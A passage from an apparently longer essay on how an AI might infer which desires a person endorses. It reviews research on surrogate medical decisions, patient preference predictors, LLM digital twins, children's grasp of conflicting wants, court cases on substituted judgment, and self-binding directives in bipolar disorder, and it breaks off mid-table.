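The more serious limit is how many questions the AI can ask. Participants in the Würzburg study of everyday desires reported about 38 desires each in a week, although the signals covered only about a quarter of their day. That suggests roughly twenty desires a day. Few people would tolerate an AI that asked about each one, whatever a company's rules say about checking with users, and some people can't answer at all. The AI would do better to save its questions for recurring wants that have a downside for the person, and only when the answer would change what it does. Ana's scrolling meets these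 conditions, but her thirst doesn't. The AI could also ask about a class of wants at once, but it would then have to judge whether her answer about videos in bed also covers the game she has started playing on the train.

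## Predictions by relatives and by AI models

An AI that can't put every question to Ana could try to predict her answers instead. Families do something similar when a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions. Researchers have measured how often families guess correctly, and more recently have begun to test language models in much the same way.

### How well relatives predict

When a patient can't make her own medical decisions, a surrogate, often a spouse or another close relative, makes them for her. In many countries the surrogate has to use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen rather than what seems best for her. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this standard into the question of what the patient would decide in her current circumstances if she were capable of deciding, and the moral claim that the surrogate should act on the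 answer. The standard works only for someone who once had relevant views, so it doesn't suit a baby.

Researchers test a surrogate's predictions while the patient can still speak, because an unconscious patient can't confirm them. The patient reads a description of a medical crisis and says whether she would want treatment. Her surrogate separately reads the same description and predicts her answer. The surrogate's accuracy is the share of predictions that match the patient's answers.

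*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 such studies, which covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

An accuracy of 68% is modest, since a coin toss would be right half the time if the only answers were yes and no. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) says that surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best. The patient's own wishes matter most in those cases. Some mismatches may not be the surrogate's fault, since patients also change their answers from one occasion to the next.

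Surrogates may also depart from a patient's wishes when they know them. Lauren Hersch Nicholas of the University of Colorado and her colleagues studied this in an experiment that *JAMA Network Open* published in October 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026), nearly 6,000 people each considered two invented cases. In both, an 85-year-old who already depended on others' help was unconscious in hospital with a sudden, severe illness. Only one patient had dementia. The researchers randomly varied other details, such as the patient's sex, the surrogate's relationship to the patient, and whether the decision was about a ventilator or a feeding tube. Respondents said what they thought the surrogate should choose.

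Overall, 21.5% of respondents backed life-sustaining treatment for the patient with dementia and 39.8% for the patient without dementia. Some of the patients had an advance directive, a document recording the treatment they would want if they could no longer say. In *Study Finds Dementia Influences Decisions About Life-Sustaining Treatment*, Pieters breaks down the results by what the directive requested.

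| Advance directive | Backed treatment, patient with dementia | Backed treatment, patient without dementia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 38.9% |
| Requests life-sustaining treatment | 41.0% | 66.3% |
| Requests comfort care | 7.6% | 14.4% |

A directive requesting treatment raised support for treatment by 25 points for patients with dementia and 27 points for those without, so respondents gave weight to what patients had written. But a gap between the two groups remained, which both news reports put at about 19 points, though the percentages in the table differ by 25. Most respondents still didn't recommend treatment for a patient with dementia who had asked for it in writing.

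Nicholas attributes much of this to people's assumptions about what life with dementia is like. But Psychiatric News notes that the cases left out how severe the dementia was and how likely the patient was to survive. Some respondents may have imagined a hopeless situation and doubted that the patient was thinking of one when she wrote the directive.

Respondents who would want life-sustaining treatment for themselves were also more likely to recommend it for the patient. In an earlier experiment, Nicholas, Langa and colleagues, in *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, had found that people tended to choose what they would want for themselves when the patient's wishes were unclear. This isn't an unreasonable way to guess about a stranger, but it is an inaccurate one. Suppose 70% of people would refuse some treatment. A surrogate who knows nothing of the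 patient's views, and simply goes by her own, will be right if both of them would refuse or both would accept:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

If she ignored her own view and always guessed that the patient would refuse, she would be right 70% of the time. Real relatives resemble each other more than strangers do, so they should do somewhat better than this by going by their own views. Still, if an AI asked Ana's sister whether Ana is glad to want her nightly videos, the answer might mostly reflect the sister's own opinion of people who scroll in bed.

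### Predictors that use surveys or a person's own writing

If guessing the majority view can predict a patient's wishes better than a relative can, a statistical model that takes the patient's characteristics into account should do better still. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed building one, which they called a patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the design, in which researchers would survey many people about their age, sex, education, religion, health, values and experiences, and ask what treatment they would want in various hypothetical situations. They would then fit a model of how the answers vary with these characteristics. When a patient lost the ability to decide, doctors would enter her characteristics and get the probability that she would want a given treatment.

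Earp and colleagues illustrate this with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would have wanted doctors to keep feeding her through a tube. The predictor might estimate that most young women of a similar background would not want this. But S might be an exception, and some critics of the proposal argue that a decision on her behalf should draw on her own reasons and values, not on those of people who resemble her.

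Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalized version. They would fine-tune a large language model on text by or about the patient, such as her emails, blog posts and medical records. They would also use her answers to questionnaires about treatment or, if she hadn't filled any in, answers from people close to her. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how sure she would be, and how she would want others to make the decision, for example how involved her family should be. They call this last kind of preference "second-order", though it is about how decisions are made, whereas Frankfurt used the term for a person's attitudes toward her own desires.

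By April 2026 they had not finished a detailed prototype. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025) describes the closest existing system, which is simpler. It was built with data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and aging, and it predicted whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One version used only demographic data, another used information a hospital would probably have on file, and a third added more about the person's preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6%, on people whose answers the system hadn't seen in training. All three versions predicted people's answers better than their partners did.

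This is good evidence that a computer can match or beat a partner at predicting a person's answer to one life-and-death question. It is weaker evidence for personalization, since the version given only demographic facts also beat the partners. An accuracy of 70.6% also means that the prediction was wrong for about three people in ten.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, doubts that a model trained on a patient's writing can add much. If the patient wrote about what she would want, her family and doctors would do better to read her own words and consider when she wrote them, to whom, and whether she was joking. Training strips out much of this context. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model will still produce an answer in something like her voice, but it will base that answer on patterns learned from other people. Marchegiani imagines a model that has picked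 up a correlation between ordering Chinese food, watching horror films and refusing life support. It might predict a patient's choice correctly on this basis, but only by treating her like everyone else who shares her tastes. Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that finds the patient's relevant statements and shows them word for word.

The same danger exists for Ana. If she once wrote to a friend that the hour with her phone is the best part of her day, an AI should rely on that message rather than on an imitation of her. If she never wrote anything like that, a model trained on her messages could still produce a warm and funny defense of scrolling that sounds exactly like her, and readers couldn't tell that she had never thought any of it.

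But many cases lie between these two, because a person's writing often bears on a question without answering it. Perhaps Ana has never mentioned her scrolling but has written a good deal about guilt, rest and how little she cares about productivity. A search tool could find these passages, but someone would still have to work out what they imply. In medicine, Marchegiani leaves that to relatives and doctors, and relatives' record of predicting patients' wishes isn't encouraging. A model that gave its prediction along with the passages behind it would have some of the advantages of both a search tool and a predictive model. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes something like this. In its example, a model cites a 1990 email, in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate,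 as a relevant but not decisive reason.

### Digital twins

Most tests of whether language models can predict a particular person are outside medicine. A "digital twin" is a model meant to answer new questions as one real person would, using what she has said before. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built such twins from interviews and compared their answers with the interviewees' own answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that twins built from interviews scored 0.83, and that adding survey answers raised this to 0.86. Twins given only demographic facts scored 0.74. Scores were 0.80 on a personality questionnaire and 0.66 on economic games, in which people make choices about money.

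These scores allow for the fact that people don't always agree with themselves. For the survey, the calculation was

normalized accuracy = (share of her answers that the twin matches) / (share of her answers that she repeats two weeks later)

If people repeated 80% of their answers, a twin with an adjusted score of 0.83 would match only about 66% of their answers. The adjustment is fair, because a twin shouldn't be expected to predict a person's answers better than her own earlier answers do. But in this example, an AI that acted on the twin's answers would still be wrong about a third of the time.

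Later tests have made the value of personal information look less certain. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins with rich data about each individual had an average accuracy of 0.748. Twins that knew only demographic facts scored 0.746, and the difference was not statistically significant. Random answers scored 0.629. Here accuracy depends on how far the twin misses by:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / length of the scale

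A twin can score well on this measure by giving answers near the middle of the scale. If people's answers were spread evenly along the scale, a twin that always chose the midpoint would miss by a quarter of the scale on average and score 0.75. Real answers are less evenly spread, but a score of 0.748 doesn't by itself show that a twin's answers reflect anything about the person it imitates.

A method's accuracy about a group can differ from its accuracy about one person, as the following example with invented numbers shows. Five people rate from 1 to 5 how glad they are that they want to use their phones in the evening, and two methods are used to predict their ratings.

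| | Ratings of the five people | Average rating | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they said | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | |
| Method A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Method B | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 0.75 |

Method A gets the group's average exactly right and has the higher accuracy, but it doesn't distinguish between any of these people. Method B rates everyone a point too high but ranks them correctly from most to least glad. A is better for a company that wants to know how its users feel in general. B would be more useful to an AI deciding what to do for one of them, especially once someone had noticed the one-point error. For this reason, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* also measures correlation, which shows how well twins capture the differences between people.

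*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models behave like Method A. The researchers asked models to fill in personality questionnaires as particular people would, based on either text those people had written or their true personality scores. In many cases the answers stayed close to the population average, or to the model's own version of a typical person. Average errors could still be low, because most people are fairly near the average, so the researchers looked separately at people with unusually high or low scores. GPT-4 showed the most convincing signs of predicting individuals, though only for some traits. It dates from 2023, so newer models may do better.

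Critics of the personalized predictor had worried that even a model trained on a patient's own writing might fall back on the most common view in its original training data. Earp and colleagues replied that this was a technical problem, and that only experiments could show how serious it was. The twin studies suggest that it is fairly serious, at least for the methods tested so far, and that it matters most for people with unusual attitudes. Suppose most people Ana's age say they wish they didn't want their phones at night. A twin that predicts the average person's answer will be right about most of them, but it will predict that Ana disowns her scrolling even if she is one of the few who are delighted with it. The twin was supposed to help the AI recognize such people.

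Personal information helped in Park and colleagues' work but hardly at all in the 2025 test. One possible reason is that interviews reveal more than questionnaires do. Another is that the 2025 test asked for predictions about matters unlike those in the personal data. The second possibility would be a problem for Ana's AI, since people rarely discuss their attitudes toward their own wants. The format of the information may matter too. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) notes that condensing interviews into summaries barely reduced accuracy in Park and colleagues' work, but that summaries did worse than full records in Twin-2K-500, a later collection of survey answers. An AI that kept only a short profile of Ana might lose the details that make her different from other people.

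### Questions with no answer key

Each of these tests compares a prediction with an answer that someone gave. In Twin-2K-500, 2,058 respondents each answered 500 questions, and researchers set aside the answers to 88 of them. A respondent's digital twin sees the other answers, predicts the missing ones, and is scored on how close its predictions are to the respondent's own answers.

Earp and colleagues explain why nobody can confirm a prediction of what a patient who can no longer decide would want. She may have left no record of her wishes, and nobody can ask her now. Nobody can ask her later if she dies without the treatment, and if she recovers, her answer may differ from the one she would have given before, because the illness may have changed her. The best available substitute is to test predictors on people who can still answer, including, where possible, people who are about to lose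 that ability. Some doubt remains, because a healthy person imagining a coma may not choose as she would in a real crisis.

In most of these medical cases, however, researchers can at least suppose that the patient had an attitude that is no longer accessible. Ana may never have formed any attitude toward her wish to scroll. If so, there is nothing for a twin to predict correctly or incorrectly, but it will still produce an answer, as it would for any other question.

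An AI company could try to get around this by sampling. It could ask 1,000 randomly chosen users whether they are glad to want their nightly videos, and train a model to predict their answers from their other data. If the model did well on users it hadn't been trained on, it should do about as well on similar users whom nobody asked, which would support a claim such as "Ana would probably say yes". But some of the 1,000 users would make up an answer on the spot, while others would report an opinion they had held for years, and the model would learn to predict both kinds of answer without distinguishing them. Even if it predicted every answer correctly, its predictions could still fail to show which users had endorsed anything before they were asked.

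The company could also ask users whether they had ever thought about the matter, and train the model to predict that too. This would be an improvement, because the model could indicate that Ana probably has no view. But its score would depend on people's memories of whether they had thought about the matter, and a person can hold a standing attitude without remembering when she formed it. No one could check the prediction about Ana without asking her, and asking might give her the attitude the model had predicted she lacked. A good score would therefore be some evidence about which users lack an endorsement, but much weaker evidence than a good score on questions people had already answered.

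### Whether a correct prediction is enough

Even if a twin predicted Ana's answers almost perfectly, some philosophers would object that a prediction of her decision is still not her decision. In the medical debate, Earp and colleagues distinguish two views of what it takes to respect a patient's autonomy. On one, the surrogate only has to choose what the patient would have chosen. On the other, it also matters how the surrogate arrives at the choice. Critics who hold the second view argue that a decision made for a patient should rest on the reasons she would have considered, and that a machine can't appreciate those reasons even when it gets the answer right.

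Earp and colleagues reply that nobody requires human surrogates to understand a patient's reasons. If a woman told her husband last month that she would refuse a ventilator, he can report this without understanding why, and few people would say he had failed to respect her autonomy. Many patients can't explain their own preferences either. This seems a good answer to the complaint that machines don't understand reasons, but it is a less convincing defense of predictions based on statistics about other people, because the husband is passing on something his wife actually decided.

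Another objection is that people may care how others work out their wishes. Someone might not want an algorithm to infer her views on dying from her social media posts, however accurate it was. Earp and colleagues would let people decline the system or choose which data it may use. These preferences can also depend on what people know. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which only 21.8% of patients still prioritized involving their families after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want.

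The strongest argument for acting on a prediction is that an unconscious patient can't decide anything, so the alternative is someone else's guess. This doesn't apply to Ana, who is awake and can speak for herself. If her AI predicts that she is glad to want her videos and acts on that without telling her, it has made a judgment she could easily have made herself. That may be justified to spare her a question about small, reversible matters, such as which video comes next. It is harder to justify when the decision is to lock her phone every night for her own good.

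A prediction can also help a person decide for herself. Earp and colleagues mention other bioethicists' suggestion that a predictor could draft an advance directive while the patient is still well, for her to approve or correct. Ana's AI could likewise show her its guesses about what she wants, label them as guesses, and give her an easy way to say that she has no view. It would have to be careful, since people often accept and defend opinions that a questionnaire has wrongly attributed to them. But whatever she approved after thinking about it would be her own endorsement, so the AI would no longer need to predict it.

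## Young children and people in acute crisis

Most adults can correct an AI's prediction about them by thinking about their lives and saying how they feel. A four-year-old may not be able to do this yet, and an adult in the middle of a manic episode may be temporarily unable to. The adult usually had considered views before the crisis and will probably have them again afterward. A small child has never had considered views, so an AI has no earlier ones to consult.

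Suppose Ana has a four-year-old niece, Mia, who wants another cartoon at bedtime, and a friend, Daniel, who has bipolar disorder. Every few years Daniel becomes manic, hardly sleeps, refuses his medication and wants to put his savings into a business he thought of that morning.

### What children understand about wanting

Frankfurt counted young children as wantons, as the Pomona College notes record. His claim was part of a philosophical theory, and psychologists don't seem to have tested it directly. They have done related tests of when children understand that a person can want and not want the same thing at once. They sometimes call this a Ulysses conflict, after the hero who wanted to hear the Sirens' songs but not to die for it.

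*Preschool-aged children recognize ambivalence* (Rostad and Pexman, 2015) describes a 2005 study in which Choe, Keil and Bloom tested children aged four to seven. Some of the children watched a video of a person who wanted something but hesitated and looked at it longingly. When participants answered questions about it in their own words, only adults mentioned a conflict. In a second experiment, participants chose among three thought bubbles, which showed a person wanting to eat cookies, not wanting to, or feeling both at the same time. Seven-year-olds chose the third bubble more often than chance, but adults chose it only 65% of the time, so the story probably gave too few clues.

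In later experiments, the stories stated both desires outright, and younger children began to succeed. In one story, David wants to ride a bicycle because he loves the hill near his house, but also doesn't want to because he fell last time and hurt his knee. Guessing would give the right answer a third of the time. Four-year-olds were right 13% of the time, five-year-olds 52%, six-year-olds 83% and seven-year-olds 88%. Rostad and Pexman then simplified the task further by letting children put pictures into a puppet's thought bubble. Of 20 four-year-olds, eight were right every time and ten were wrong every time. Most five-year-olds succeeded. According to a University of Göttingen conference poster on 66 children aged three to six, children begin to recognize a related kind of conflict in themselves, as well as in others, at around their fourth birthday.

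None of this shows that a child has second-order desires. A child who understands David has only recognized two first-order desires about one bicycle.

Starmans and Bloom came closer in *When the Spirit Is Willing, but the Flesh Is Weak* (2016) by asking children to judge people partly by their desires. The Association for Psychological Science's *Adults Value Overcoming Temptation, Kids Value Moral Purity* describes their first experiment, with 65 children aged three to five and 61 adults. Participants heard about two children who both kept a promise to tidy up. One found it easy, and the other was tempted to break it. Asked who deserved a prize, 78% of the children chose the one who found it easy, while 69% of the adults chose the one who was tempted. Further experiments found the same difference between adults and children up to the age of eight.

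A four-year-old who thinks less of a girl for wanting to break her promise seems to be evaluating someone else's desire. If the child can judge her own desires the same way, she can disown one of them. Starmans suggests that children may seldom feel a desire to be good and a desire to be bad at the same time, which would give them few occasions to do this.

But the children may have been judging something other than desires. Zhao and Kushnir (2022), in *When it's not easy to do the right thing*, changed the stories so that they no longer mentioned any wish to do the right thing. For example, a girl would like to play outside but helps her brother instead. Eight- and nine-year-olds now agreed with adults that she deserved more praise than a girl who didn't want to do anything else. Six- and seven-year-olds agreed only when helping was physically hard. Neither children nor adults inferred that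 the girl must have wanted to help. Zhao and Kushnir conclude that people think an obligation moves someone to act without first making them want to. If so, Mia could know that she ought to hand over the tablet and still have no attitude toward her desire to watch the cartoon.

Attempts at self-control are another possible sign of a second-order desire. *Some Middle School Students Want Behavior Commitment Devices* (Robinson, Pons and colleagues, 2018) reviews how children cope when they can have two marshmallows if they wait before eating one. Preschoolers tend to make waiting harder, for example by imagining the taste. By first grade most know that covering the marshmallow helps, but they don't consistently understand how and why to arrange their surroundings this way until middle school. Even then, a child may cover the marshmallow simply because they want two, which is not a second-order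 desire.

Robinson and colleagues also offered commitment devices to students in grades five to eight, mostly aged 10 to 14. The experiment included 1,205 students at five American schools that pay symbolic dollars for good behavior. Students could set a goal of earning 10% more than usual in the coming week. Some could also agree to lose 20% of an average week's pay if they missed the goal. Over a third accepted the penalty when they had to sign up for it, and more than half kept it when the researchers had enrolled them by default. The penalty had no effect on their behavior.

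A student who chooses a penalty presumably expects that some of her later wants will get in her way. Most of the experiments with younger children can't show that they expect this. Some students whom the researchers enrolled by default may simply not have bothered to leave. Frankfurt is probably right about toddlers. From about age four, children gradually acquire the abilities needed to disown a want, at different ages and in no fixed order. An AI that knew only that Mia was four couldn't tell whether she had any second-order desires, but it could reasonably expect few.

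### Caring without reflecting

If Mia has no second-order desires, Frankfurt's theory gives us no reason to treat any of her wants as more her own than the others. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska disagrees in *Caring and Internality* (2007). She starts from the observation that young children and people with Alzheimer's disease can care about things, and argues that people can care, and can have desires that are internal, meaning truly their own, without reflecting on their motives.

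Jaworska describes caring about something as a pattern of emotions and desires that fit together over time. Suppose Mia has a rabbit. She is happy when it eats, worried when it hides, relieved when it comes out, and miserable for days when it is ill. These feelings make sense together because they all depend on how the rabbit is doing. Her wish to check on it before bed belongs to the pattern, so it is her own in a way that a sudden wish for another cartoon may not be. The wish can be her own even if she isn't glad to have it or hasn't noticed it.

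This gives an AI something it could observe. Bratman's policies also organize a person's desires over time, but they are intentions about how to weigh those desires. Mia can care about her rabbit without forming any such intentions. A parent or an AI would need to see her show several kinds of feeling on different days, because a single tantrum could be about almost anything.

However, Mia's caring is an attitude toward the rabbit, whereas endorsement is an attitude toward one's own desires. In adults the two can conflict. A woman may care deeply about a former partner who treated her badly, yet wish she had no desire to see him. On Jaworska's view, her caring makes the desire hers, but she disowns it, so the endorsed-desire standard would not count it. Mia probably has no attitude toward her desires that could overrule what she cares about. Caring is therefore a reasonable substitute for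 endorsement in her case, though using it changes the standard.

The substitute also covers only some of Mia's wants. She wants the blue cup, five more minutes in the bath and a different sock, and these may have nothing to do with anything she cares about. An AI also shouldn't grant every want that does come from caring. If Mia wants to give the rabbit chocolate because she loves it, a helpful adult will say no, since chocolate is bad for rabbits. This is like Fred's request for the wrong box, because the adult uses a fact Mia doesn't know to serve something she already cares about. Mia could understand the explanation tonight.

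### Consent from the adult she will become

Parents are more likely to defend a bedtime by saying that the child will thank them later than by appealing to what she cares about now. Gerald Dworkin turned this thought into an argument in his 1972 essay "Paternalism". He compared a parent's restrictions to a bet that the child will eventually see the point of them, and he called the agreement the parent is counting on "future-oriented consent". This consent depends on what the child will come to welcome, even if she objects to it now.

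A person's later approval of an intervention is suspect when the intervention produced that approval, and this is very hard to avoid with children. Suppose Mia's parents could raise her in either of two ways. In one, she has strict bedtimes, no screens and a lot of piano practice, and she grows up to admire discipline and thanks them. In the other, she stays up watching cartoons with her family, grows up to value spontaneity, and is thankful that her parents weren't strict. Mia would approve of either upbringing as an adult, so her parents can't use her later approval to choose between them.

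When an AI changed Ana's preferences over a year, we could object that in January she had wanted to read novels, but Mia has no earlier preferences about how to live. A limit on how much an AI may influence someone also needs a baseline, and for a child every baseline is some way of bringing her up. Even leaving her alone with a tablet would shape her, so it can't serve as a baseline free of influence.

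Dworkin's argument works better for some restrictions. Almost any adult Mia could become will be glad that her parents kept her out of traffic and treated her ear infections. If they hadn't, she would almost certainly wish they had, so her approval doesn't depend on a particular upbringing. But we can predict it only because staying alive and being able to hear are useful to someone with nearly any set of values. Her parents could give that as their reason without mentioning her consent. Future consent is most convincing where it agrees with a judgment about the child's interests, and it is of little use for decisions about piano lessons and screen time, where parents most need guidance.

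### A judgment the person could never have made

Mia will probably be able to reflect on her wants one day, but Joseph Saikewicz never would. A Massachusetts court had to decide for him in the 1970s. He was 67 and had lived in state institutions since 1923. Experts put his mental age at under three. He communicated with gestures and grunts and couldn't tell people whether he was in pain.

In April 1976 doctors found that Saikewicz had a form of leukemia that is always fatal. Chemotherapy offered a 30 to 40% chance of a remission, probably lasting 2 to 13 months. It would make him sicker at first, and the drugs would have to drip into his veins for 12 or 24 hours a day, for up to five days. He wouldn't understand why, so staff would probably have to tie him down. Without treatment he would die within weeks or months, probably without pain. Most people who can choose for themselves choose chemotherapy.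 A judge nevertheless ordered doctors not to give it to him, and the state's highest court agreed in July. He died of pneumonia that September, without pain.

Justice Liacos, writing for the court in *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977), applied substituted judgment, under which the right decision was the one Saikewicz would have made if he had been competent. That decision had to take into account that he was in fact incompetent and would remain so.

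It is hard to make sense of a competent Saikewicz. A competent man would know what the needles were for, and much of what made the treatment so bad for Saikewicz was that he wouldn't know. The court therefore had to imagine a man who understands the treatment when he chooses it but won't understand it when he undergoes it. He is much like a guardian choosing for somebody else.

Liacos contrasted the case with that of Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a persistent vegetative state whose father had been close to her for many years. Nobody knew Saikewicz that well. His two sisters, the only relatives found, chose not to take part. The court also did not think that the popularity of chemotherapy settled what he would have wanted. It thought it better to ask whether most people would agree to treatment if they knew only that something strange and painful would happen to them, in an unfamiliar place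 and perhaps under restraint, for reasons they could not understand.

That is a good question, but it can be answered without knowing Saikewicz's values. The court based its decision on his fear, his pain and the small chance of benefit. These all concern his interests, and they seem to justify the decision.

The court avoided putting it that way because several earlier courts had held that the best interests of an incompetent person in immediate danger of dying always required treatment. A competent person could refuse, so Liacos thought such a rule treated Saikewicz as someone of lesser dignity. He also quoted a law professor, John Robertson, who argued that even if a court got someone's preferences wrong, the person could still agree that it had treated him fairly, provided it had good reason for its conclusion. This requires less than Dworkin's future consent, because the person has to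 accept only that the court reasoned fairly and needn't be glad of the result.

Substituted judgment can justify much harsher decisions when nobody can contradict them. *Matter of McKnight* describes a 1987 settlement over a private facility in Massachusetts and the use of substituted judgment to authorize "aversive procedures" on clients, meaning unpleasant treatment intended to discourage a behavior. A court that approves such a procedure this way in effect finds that the client would have chosen it. It can also be hard to separate a person's own judgment from other people's view of his interests. In *Custody of a Minor*, a dispute about an order not to resuscitate a child in state care, the lawyers asked whether a judge had misapplied the "substituted judgment — best interests" tests, as if they were a single test.

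In 2014 the United Nations committee that monitors the disability rights convention issued General Comment No. 1, which tells governments to stop appointing people to decide for adults with disabilities and to help those adults decide for themselves. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, others must go by the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of the person's best interests.

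For Saikewicz, this would have involved asking the staff who knew him what his gestures usually meant, what frightened or comforted him, and how he had reacted to earlier treatment. Unlike the court's test, it would not have required anyone to imagine him as competent, which is a clear advantage. The decision would probably have been the same, because fighting off a needle is hard to interpret as wanting it.

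But this kind of behavior can be ambiguous. In *Matter of Spring*, another Massachusetts case, a man on dialysis sometimes kicked nurses and pulled the needles out of his arm, and staff heavily sedated him to control him. While competent, he had never said what he would want in such circumstances. His wife and son believed he would have asked to stop dialysis. He might have resisted because he wanted to stop, or only because the needles hurt.

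Some critics of the General Comment reply that a "best interpretation" is still a decision by someone else. The psychiatrist George Szmukler objects more specifically that a person's will and her preferences can conflict. He understands the will as her lasting commitments and values, and preferences as what she is inclined to do at the moment. An instruction to respect both doesn't help when they conflict, as they do when Daniel refuses medication that he took willingly for two years. Szmukler would generally give priority to the will, which makes his view similar to the endorsed-desire standard.

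The committee's position on psychiatry is the most disputed. It rejects the idea that illness can impair someone's capacity to decide, and it has called for an end to all involuntary treatment. In 2015 the psychologist Melvyn Freeman and colleagues objected that this could deprive people with mental illness of other rights, including the rights to health and life. Many people with bipolar disorder also seem to disagree with the committee.

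### What people with bipolar disorder ask for in advance

Before his next episode, Daniel could sign a self-binding directive, which instructs clinicians to treat him if the episode is severe, even if he refuses. The directive is a commitment device, like a gym contract, but it gives much clearer evidence of what he endorses. Someone who accepts a penalty for missing the gym may only want to be fitter, whereas Daniel would be saying that clinicians should disregard a particular refusal, even though he expects to mean it when he makes it.

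*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list in late 2017. 932 people with the disorder completed it. When asked whether it was a good idea for someone to have her advance plan respected "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness", 77% of them said yes, 13% were neutral and 10% said no.

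The researchers then analyzed the reasons that 565 of these people gave in their own words. Among the 463 who supported the idea, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking. One wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon." This is a normative assumption, but the person made it herself. Among the 65 who opposed the idea, 40% said that their thinking when unwell is valid, and about half had practical worries about drafting the directives or carrying them out.

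Support was 82% among those who gave reasons, but the 77% is the better estimate because neutral respondents were much less likely to give reasons. Even that figure may be too high for people with bipolar disorder in general. Only 5.61% of the mailing list completed the survey or a parallel one for carers, and those who gave reasons were mostly white, female and well educated. The question also began by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement.

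The respondents knew what they were being asked about. Of those who gave reasons, 62% had been in a psychiatric hospital, and about a third had experienced compulsory detention (36% of supporters and 25% of opponents). *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier report on the same survey, found that people who had experienced compulsory treatment were more interested in self-binding, as were those who trusted mental health services. People who avoided services altogether because they had been detained may have been less likely to be on the mailing list.

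In that report, 88% of respondents also wanted to plan their care before losing the capacity to decide, but 64% hadn't done so. A person in crisis may therefore have a firm view about whether others should overrule him but have left no record of it. An AI shouldn't assume that Daniel shares the majority's view, since one respondent in ten rejected the idea, and someone can approve of directives in general without wanting one himself.

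Another problem is deciding when a signed directive applies. It is usually meant to allow treatment early, before the damage is done, but at that stage the person may still be able to make his own decisions. If Daniel says in the first week of an episode that he has changed his mind about medication, the reason may be his illness, or it may be a bad year of side effects. The General Comment accepts advance planning but says the person should decide when a plan takes effect, and that this should not depend on a test of mental capacity.

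*Matter of Guardianship of Roe* (1981), a Massachusetts decision on a guardian's powers, gives great weight to a preference that someone expressed while presumably competent, unless on reflection he would not act on it in his changed circumstances. This exception is sensible because people cannot foresee everything, but it means that even with a recorded wish, we may still have to ask what Daniel would decide if he could think it over.

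### What patients say afterward

Daniel's later opinion is also easier to interpret than Mia's, because we can compare it with what he thought before the crisis. If he was careful with money for ten years, spent wildly for three weeks, and was then grateful that someone had stopped him, he probably regained his earlier attitude rather than acquiring a new one from the treatment.

*Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe, 2016) analyzed data on 2,030 patients detained in hospitals in ten European countries between 2003 and 2005. Three months after admission, interviewers asked patients to rate their admission from 0 ("entirely wrong") to 10 ("entirely right"). Of the 1,353 who answered, 62.6% gave a rating above 5. The researchers counted the other 37.4% as disapproving, although some of them chose the neutral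 midpoint.

A third of the patients had dropped out by then. The share of all patients who approved would be 42% if none of the missing patients did and 75% if all of them did. Also, only about half the patients at each center were eligible for the study, and about 48% of those agreed to join, so roughly a quarter took part. *Coerced Hospital Admission and Symptom Change*, a study of both involuntary and voluntary psychiatric patients, reports that those who stayed in contact closely resembled the original sample in sex, employment, diagnosis and severity of symptoms. This is only partly reassuring, because two patients with the same diagnosis and symptoms can have opposite opinions of the hospital, and the angrier one seems less likely to agree to an interview.

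Patients whom staff medicated by force or strong pressure after admission were also less likely to approve of the admission later. Of these patients, 57.7% approved, compared with 64.6% of the others. The difference remained after McLaughlin and colleagues adjusted for diagnosis, symptoms and country. A patient could think he needed to be in hospital and still resent what happened there, and a single rating can't separate the two.

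An AI shouldn't use 62.6% as its estimate of the chance that Daniel will approve of being overruled. That figure describes people whose condition had already persuaded doctors to detain them. An AI that intervened whenever someone stopped sleeping and talked excitedly about a business would act in many milder cases and might mistake ordinary enthusiasm for illness, so we would expect fewer people to thank it. The study also has no comparable group of people whom doctors considered detaining but left alone, some of whom might have been equally glad of that decision.

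Someone who has had an eating disorder since she was thirteen may have no adult views from before the illness. *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders*, an interview study, found that patients mostly viewed inpatient treatment negatively, and over half had undergone formal compulsory treatment. Many nevertheless acknowledged later that inpatient or involuntary care had been necessary, particularly for their nutrition. When a patient has no earlier adult views to compare it with, such approval is open to some of the same doubts as an adult's approval of how she was treated as a child.

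### What each fallback costs

When an AI can't find out what someone endorses now, it could go by what they currently want, what they endorsed earlier, what it expects them to approve of later, or what is in their interests. The table shows the drawbacks each option would have for Mia and Daniel.

| Fallback | Cost for a young child | Cost for a person in acute crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Present wants | She has no protection from harms she can't foresee, such as traffic or months of lost sleep | He may lose his savings or his health to a want that he disowned when well |
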